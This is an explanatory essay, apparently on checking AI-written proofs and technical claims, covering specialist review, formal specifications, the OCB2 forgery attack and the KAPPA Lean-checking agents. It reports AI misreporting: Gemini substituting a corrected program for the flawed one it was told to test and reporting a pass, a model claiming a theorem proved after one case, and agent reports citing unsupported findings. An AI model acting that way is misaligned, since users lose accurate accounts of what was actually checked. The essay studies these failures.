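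It is safer to pay specialists for their time, whatever their verdict, than to pay them only for confirmed errors. Suppose one proof in ten is flawed and a specialist catches 90% of the flaws. If paid only for confirmed errors, the specialist would earn a payment for about one proof in 11. For the specialist to average 1,500 dollars per proof, each payment would have to be about 17,000 dollars, which would be a strong incentive to describe a harmless gap as a fatal error.

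Who pays reviewers matters too. AGMAI began when OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, argues that the group is independent partly because its members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality. Nine people can give advice for free, but it would be unreasonable to expect 1,100 days of unpaid reading. AGMAI proposes that AI companies provide the funding and that existing nonprofit institutions decide who receives it. Reviewers would then have less reason to fear losing future work over a negative report.

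For a young mathematician, credit may matter more than money, and someone who spends a month confirming an AI-written proof finishes without a theorem of their own. In late October, the Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians to discuss such problems. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that hiring and promotion committees give credit for formalization and for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also recommends giving less weight to being the first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool can prove it with little work. For large collaborations, it suggests listing each person's role, such as analysis, validation or writing.

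These changes would make checking more attractive, but how much depends on how hiring committees treat that work. A postdoctoral researcher who spends a year checking proofs now takes a career risk that a tenured professor doesn't.

In a small field, almost everyone qualified to check a proof has a stake in the outcome. A mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for ten years may know better than anyone where an AI-written proof is likely to fail, but may also want it to fail. Others may have theorems that depend on the result, or may work for the company that released it. Some may refuse to check the proof at all. 金融界 reports that a group whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association condemned the October release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that Terence Tao shared its statement.

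Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a proof with no willing reader. If a field has five specialists and each would agree to read a proof with probability one third, the chance that all five refuse is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. If the editor rules out two of them for conflicts, the chance that the other three all refuse is 30%.

It might be better to let specialists with a conflict of interest take part, provided they disclose it and explain their objections in detail. If a hostile specialist says that a theorem holds only almost everywhere, they can point to the page where the proof falls short, and others can check it. Approval from a friendly specialist is harder to check, so the editor should look for someone independent before relying on it.

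### What to ask a specialist

Specialists can often answer a narrow question much faster than they can referee a paper. Proofs and Prompts gives an example from Friedman, who once described a research problem to a famous mathematician in his field. The mathematician quickly picked out certain hypotheses that a solution would need, a conclusion that had taken Friedman and his advisor several months to reach.

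An editor could first show the specialist only the theorem and ask which assumptions it should need and which step of the proof should be hard. If the proof never uses one of those assumptions, or covers the hard step in two lines, the specialist knows where to start reading. Answering before seeing the proof also helps the specialist avoid being swayed by a persuasive argument.

Other questions can be about details. Several failures in the June test might have come to light with one of these:

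- **Is there a published theorem that gives absolute continuity from *every* starting state for this equation?** This was the gap in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5.
- **Is this lemma known?** The lemmas in two solutions to problem 3 would have surprised people in the field.
- **Is this the usual definition of "properly proximal"?** One solution to problem 10 had made up its own.

Someone has to choose which questions to ask the specialist. A generalist may ask about the wrong step, and an AI verifier that gets a theorem wrong in the same way as the prover may not ask about it. It is safer to give the specialist a complete list of the definitions and cited results, worded exactly as in the proof, and let them decide which ones look odd.

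Specialists should also begin with the results that other results depend on. One of the October papers, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page paper depends on two other results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October.

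If each of the three proofs independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or about 73%. Someone who reads the 62-page paper first has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of finding out later that it relied on a false or unproved result. Reading the other two proofs first avoids this, and also helps with checking any other papers that use them. Those two results are about elliptic curves and modularity, so checking them may require different specialists than checking the main paper does.

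A specialist's report is more useful if it lists what they checked and what they took on trust, so the next reader can concentrate on the unchecked parts. It should also identify the version of the proof they read, because a repair can introduce a new error. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public. If specialists instead post their reports next to the paper, in the kind of commentable repository AGMAI recommends, other readers can learn of a problem without having to rediscover it.

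### Choosing which proofs to read

Even with well-chosen questions, specialists can't read everything in full. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs have a fatal error. Specialists have time to read 200, and they catch the error in 90% of the flawed proofs they read. If they choose at random, they will read about 20 flawed proofs and catch the error in about 18.

Now suppose that an AI verifier screens all the proofs first. It flags 10% of the sound proofs, which is 90, and some share of the flawed ones. The specialists read every flagged proof and use the rest of their time on unflagged proofs chosen at random. The results depend heavily on how many of the flawed proofs the verifier flags:

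| | No screen | Screen flags 80% of flawed proofs | Screen flags 20% of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged proofs read | 0 | 170 | 110 |
| Other proofs read | 200 | 30 | 90 |
| Flawed proofs among those read | 20 | 80.7 | 28.1 |
| Flawed proofs caught | 18 | 73 | 25 |
| Flawed proofs missed | 82 | 27 | 75 |

With the better screen, for example, 80 of the 170 flagged proofs are flawed. The other 20 flawed proofs are among the 830 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 30 unflagged proofs includes about 0.7 of them on average (30 × 20/830). The specialists therefore read about 80.7 flawed proofs and catch 90% of them, or about 73.

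Reading some unflagged proofs is worthwhile even when the screen seems good, because it shows how many errors the screen misses. With the better screen, the specialists would usually find at most one error in the 30 unflagged proofs. With the worse one, they would find about seven in 90, nearly as many as the eight they would expect in 90 proofs chosen from the whole set. They would then know that the screen was missing most of the errors.

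A screen can also do well overall and still miss most of the errors that only specialists can see. Suppose 20 of the 100 flawed proofs have such errors, and the verifier flags only four of those 20, along with 76 of the other 80. It still flags 80% of the flawed proofs, and the specialists still catch about 73 in total, so the screen saves a lot of work on ordinary errors. But only about four of the 73 have errors that require a specialist, barely more than the 3.6 that random reading would have caught on average.

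Narrow questions might help more. Suppose a specialist can answer a question about the hardest citation in a proof in a tenth of the time it takes to read the whole proof, and the answer exposes half the errors that only specialists can see. Asking one such question about each of the 1,000 proofs would take half the specialists' time and expose about ten of the 20 subtle errors. In the other half, they could read 100 of the flagged proofs in full. They would catch about 50 flawed proofs in total instead of 73, but more than twice as many of the ones nobody else can catch. Meanwhile, generalists could check the verifier's objections to the remaining 70 flagged proofs.

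## What carries over to technical work that no proof checker covers?

A proof assistant can check any claim that follows from precise definitions and assumptions, whatever the field. This includes claims that a program meets its specification, security proofs in cryptography, and theorems in statistics. But a proof assistant can't determine whether a specification covers everything the program's users need, whether real attackers are limited to the moves covered by a security proof, or whether a measurement is accurate. People who know the subject still have to answer those questions, and in empirical science that is most of the work.

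### Programs that meet the wrong specification

A specification is a precise description of what a program should do. Formal verification means proving that the program meets its specification on every possible input, while a test checks only the inputs somebody tried.

If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input rules out that program, but another could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification also has to require the same number of copies of each number.

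The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and treats the gaps between them as a serious difficulty. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation.

Hickey (2026), in *SaltBench*, found that loose specifications were the most common cause of failure in one set of tests. AI agents read a short description of a function, wrote a formal specification for it in Lean, and then had to prove that their version was equivalent to one written by a person. A blind review sorted 30 failures by cause:

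- In 17, the human specification was too loose.
- In eight, the proof was too hard for the agent.
- In five, the agent's specification was wrong.

The loose specifications often covered only well-formed inputs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, for example, a person might write "if the list isn't empty, the output is its largest number". An agent might add that the output for an empty list is 0. The two versions aren't equivalent, because a program that returns 7 for an empty list meets only the first.

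The 30 failures came from eight problems, and all the failures on a given problem had the same cause, so they don't show how common loose specifications are. The loose specifications were noticed only because the agents had to match the human version exactly. If the agents had only needed to write programs that met that version, their proofs could have succeeded and nobody would have had a reason to look.

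Another human specification, for a task about counting occurrences, contradicted the benchmark's own test. It missed occurrences, so it required the answer 0 where the test expected 3. An earlier study had flagged 80 of the benchmark's 161 specifications, but not this one.

Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Lies, damned lies, and proofs*, argue that formal verification can give people false confidence in AI-written code. A wrong definition can make a proof about code trivial, as it can in mathematics. They also asked an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it passed. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls this kind of substitution particularly insidious, and prefers models that show their reasoning because he can see how they interpreted his question.

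Dougherty and von Hippel's other main concern is how much of the machine a proof covers. In a RowHammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule this out. The specification can include the compiler and the chip, but it then becomes much longer and harder to review.

One reader of the post suggested writing software directly in Lean, which would avoid errors in translating it from another language. But the compiler could still introduce errors, and someone would still have to write the specification. Dougherty and von Hippel, who work on verifying AI-written programs, think better ways to write and test specifications are an important part of the solution. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, similarly proposes that a person check the question while the verifier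 checks the answer.

A person who can't read Lean may have to rely on an AI-written explanation of the question. Hickey had two AI models look for false sentences in agents' explanations of their own Lean code, and a separate AI session then checked their objections. It rejected 58% of one reader's objections but only 6% of the other's. Hickey ultimately counted 39 of 915 sentences (4.3%) as false. No people reviewed the explanations, and the model that checked the objections came from the same company as one of the readers, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes.

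It also isn't clear yet how much verification improves AI-written code. Hickey had agents build or repair five small software components, with or without instructions to specify and verify their work, and ran hidden tests on the code. In the first run, the verifying agents cost more on all five components, up to 2.9 times as much. Across four models, their pass rate was clearly lower in 13 comparisons and clearly higher in two. But each condition had three runs, so a single failure could decide a comparison, and Hickey draws no conclusion about correctness.

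### The encryption standard with a flawed proof

OCB2 encrypts whole messages using a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time with a secret key. It also adds a tag that should let the receiver detect any change to the message. Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. A cryptographic security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also break a component that people already trust, which for OCB2 is the block cipher.

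In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were rereading the security proof of OCB2 for educational purposes and to look for possible improvements when they found a small gap. They believed OCB2 was secure, so they tried several times to repair the proof, but found an attack instead.

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, explains where the proof fails. One part of the proof shows that the general design is secure if it uses an ideal building block. Another part shows that OCB2's actual building block is good enough if the scheme follows certain rules, but OCB2 breaks one of them.

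Let E be the block cipher with its secret key, and let ⊕ combine two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Combining with the same block twice therefore cancels out. The building block can turn a block X into either of these:

L₁ ⊕ E(L₁ ⊕ X)  or  E(L₁ ⊕ X),

where L₁ is a secret mask for position 1 in the message. The rule is never to use both forms with the same mask. OCB2 uses the left-hand form for every block except the last, and the right-hand form for the last. This causes no conflict within a single message. But position 1 isn't the last position in a two-block message, and it is in a one-block message, so an attacker who shortens a message can make the receiver break the rule.

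The simplest attack uses a fixed, public block ℓ, which encodes the length of a full block:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt ℓ followed by a known block M. The encrypted blocks are C₁ = L₁ ⊕ E(L₁ ⊕ ℓ) and C₂ = M ⊕ E(L₂ ⊕ ℓ), where L₂ is the mask for position 2.
2. The attacker sends the receiver a one-block message, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the tag M ⊕ C₂. The attacker also reuses the original message's nonce, a number that determines the masks.
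3. The receiver decrypts the block as a last block by combining it with E(L₁ ⊕ ℓ), which leaves L₁ ⊕ ℓ.
4. The receiver computes the correct tag. For a one-block message this is E(L₁ ⊕ L₂ ⊕ plaintext). The two copies of L₁ cancel, which leaves E(L₂ ⊕ ℓ). This equals M ⊕ C₂, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

The attack works every time, with any block cipher, and takes almost no computation. Within three weeks of the announcement, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata showed that attackers could also read encrypted messages. In January 2019, the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), said that OCB2 should no longer be used, and the next edition of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) leaves it out.

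The flaw had been in print for 14 years. Inoue and Minematsu write in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018) that cryptographers had studied the scheme extensively and widely believed it was secure because of the proofs. Two other specialists had published a security argument in 2013 that conflicts with the attacks. To see the error, a reader had to remember a technical rule about the building block and compare the encryption of a long message with the decryption of a shorter one. According to Minematsu, the original paper covers the step where the rule matters only briefly.

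Wide use of OCB2 didn't expose the flaw either, because the scheme worked normally for honest users. Somebody had to look for an attack or reread the proof. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that the successor, OCB3, seemed safe and that Rogaway had recommended it for years. Liénardy and Lafitte (2023) later reported a smaller flaw in OCB3's proof. The proof relies on an unstated condition, and if that condition isn't met, the scheme can lose its security when the nonces are short.

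Lean could probably have caught the OCB2 error. In a formal proof, the rule would have been a hypothesis of the theorem about the building block, so the author would have had to prove that OCB2 follows it. But a formal proof would still have assumed that the block cipher is secure, which nobody has proved for AES. Specialists would also have had to check that the formal definition of an attack included everything a real attacker can do.

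### Checking the proofs in statistics papers

In statistics, AI agents can already do some of this checking. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, present software that organizes Claude agents to check a paper's proofs in Lean. The agents have to follow the paper's own argument, so they can't hide a bad step by finding a different proof. The procedure is:

1. An agent lists the paper's numbered results.
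2. Another translates each result into Lean and turns each step of its proof into a separate statement to prove.
3. A reviewing agent compares the translation with the paper. The software then records a fingerprint of the formal statement, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
4. A proving agent works through the steps and reports any that the paper doesn't justify.
5. An auditing agent recompiles the finished proof and checks it. If somebody suspects an error in the paper, a second agent has to confirm it, preferably with a counterexample in Lean.

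Results that the paper cites become named hypotheses, which a person still has to check. She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers whose authors had later corrected them, using the versions from before the corrections. It found the known error in all three:

| Subject | Error | Correction published | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts | A false proposition | The same year | 130 minutes | $36 |
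| Heavy-tailed distributions | An inequality in the wrong direction | The next year | 171 minutes | $65 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A theorem used without meeting its conditions | After seven years | 154 minutes | $36 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. The paper called one corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem requires a certain gradient to grow fast enough when the distance from the centre doubles. In the corollary, the gradient grows roughly like |x|^(β−1), where β describes how quickly the distribution's tails fall off. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the gradient by 2^(β−1). The condition holds only if this factor is at least 3, so β must be at least about 2.585. But the corollary covers every β above 2, including β = 2.5, where the factor is only about 2.8.

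The corollary is still true. The authors repaired the proof by comparing points whose distances differ by a factor of three, since 3^(β−1) is more than 3 whenever β is above 2.

KAPPA also reported nine problems that aren't in the published corrections, and She and Wang confirmed all of them by hand. Most were missing conditions in edge cases, but two theorems were false as stated.

The final reports were less reliable than the Lean proofs. A fact-checking agent found between 9 and 25 problems in each of 14 first drafts, and 12 had at least one major problem. The major problems were claims that KAPPA's records didn't support, such as a suggested correction that no reviewing agent had proposed. The fact-checker is also a language model, so it may have missed some errors.

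She and Wang also gave the three papers directly to one of the models that KAPPA uses. KAPPA classified all 23 results correctly, while the model alone got 20 right with Lean and 21 without it. Six of the model's verdicts with Lean relied on hidden assumptions, relied on narrower statements than the paper's, or lacked Lean evidence for some steps. In one, it reported a theorem as proved after proving only one of its two cases.

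These results are promising, but She and Wang chose papers that Mathlib could mostly express and whose errors they already knew. Two of the three corrections appeared before the models' training cutoff. One of KAPPA's developers has funding from Anthropic, which makes the models.

Even a perfect version of KAPPA couldn't check whether a theorem applies to a particular dataset. Many theorems require independent observations, for example, and Lean can't verify whether patients in a trial infected each other.

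### Claims about the world

A claim that a drug lowers blood pressure depends on who took the drug, how nurses measured their blood pressure, and what else changed during the trial, so it doesn't follow from definitions and axioms. Lean can check a calculation based on the recorded numbers, but not whether the numbers are right.

Hickey's report, which compares how many tokens AI agents used with and without verification, includes an example of this problem. For Google's models, the meter counted tokens in the main conversation but missed those used by the helper agents that the main agent started. This affected the verifying agents far more than the others, so the report understated how many tokens verification used until its fourth version. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the error, but somebody who knew how the agents worked might have asked whether the meter included the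 helpers.

**Replication**, or repeating a study, is good at exposing results that were due to chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial gives a positive result for 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Then 80 of the 125 positive results are right and 45 are wrong. If researchers repeat those 125 trials, they can expect about 64 correct positive results and two wrong ones. But replication doesn't help if both studies have the same flaw. If Hickey's runs had been repeated with the same meter, it would have missed the helper agents again.

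**Tests with known answers** can expose a faulty method. The planted errors in medical papers were one such test for reviewers. Hickey planted 44 bugs in programs, and the hidden tests caught all of them. But the same author wrote both the bugs and the tests, so the tests might catch fewer of someone else's bugs.

The supposedly known answer can also be wrong. She and Wang wrote answer keys for four practice papers, and KAPPA's answers differed from two of the 19 in the keys. They decided that KAPPA's answer was better in one of these cases.

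Such a test can also fail when the files being searched are incomplete. A search of Hickey's own files found the document included to show that the search worked, but not another document, which was on a server whose latest files nobody had downloaded. The test document came from the files already downloaded, so finding it couldn't reveal that others were missing.

**Independent derivation** means reaching a result by a different method, ideally from different data. When Hickey compared 94 counts of passed tests with counts published earlier, 19 disagreed. In 18 cases the two counts covered different sets of runs, and in the remaining case the older figure was out of date. Someone who had seen only one count could easily have misunderstood what it measured. But two analysts who start from the same faulty measurements can agree and both be wrong, so it takes a specialist to judge how independent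 the two derivations are.

### How late errors surface

An error usually surfaces sooner if it causes a visible failure. A crashing program gets attention quickly, whereas OCB2 encrypted and decrypted messages with no sign of trouble. The delays in this table come from individual cases, so they aren't typical values for each field.

| Field | What a computer can check | What still needs a specialist | When errors surface |
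|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether a program meets its specification | Whether the specification covers the right cases and enough of the machine | When the program fails, or when somebody compares the specification with a test or another specification |
| Cryptography | Whether a security proof follows from its assumptions | Whether the assumptions and the definition of an attack are realistic | After 14 years for OCB2 and 12 for OCB3 |
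| Statistics | Whether a theorem follows from its conditions | Whether the data meet those conditions | After less than a year to seven years in KAPPA's three test papers |
| Empirical science | Whether the calculations from recorded data are right | Whether the measurements and comparisons are sound | When somebody measures the same thing in a different way, which may never happen |
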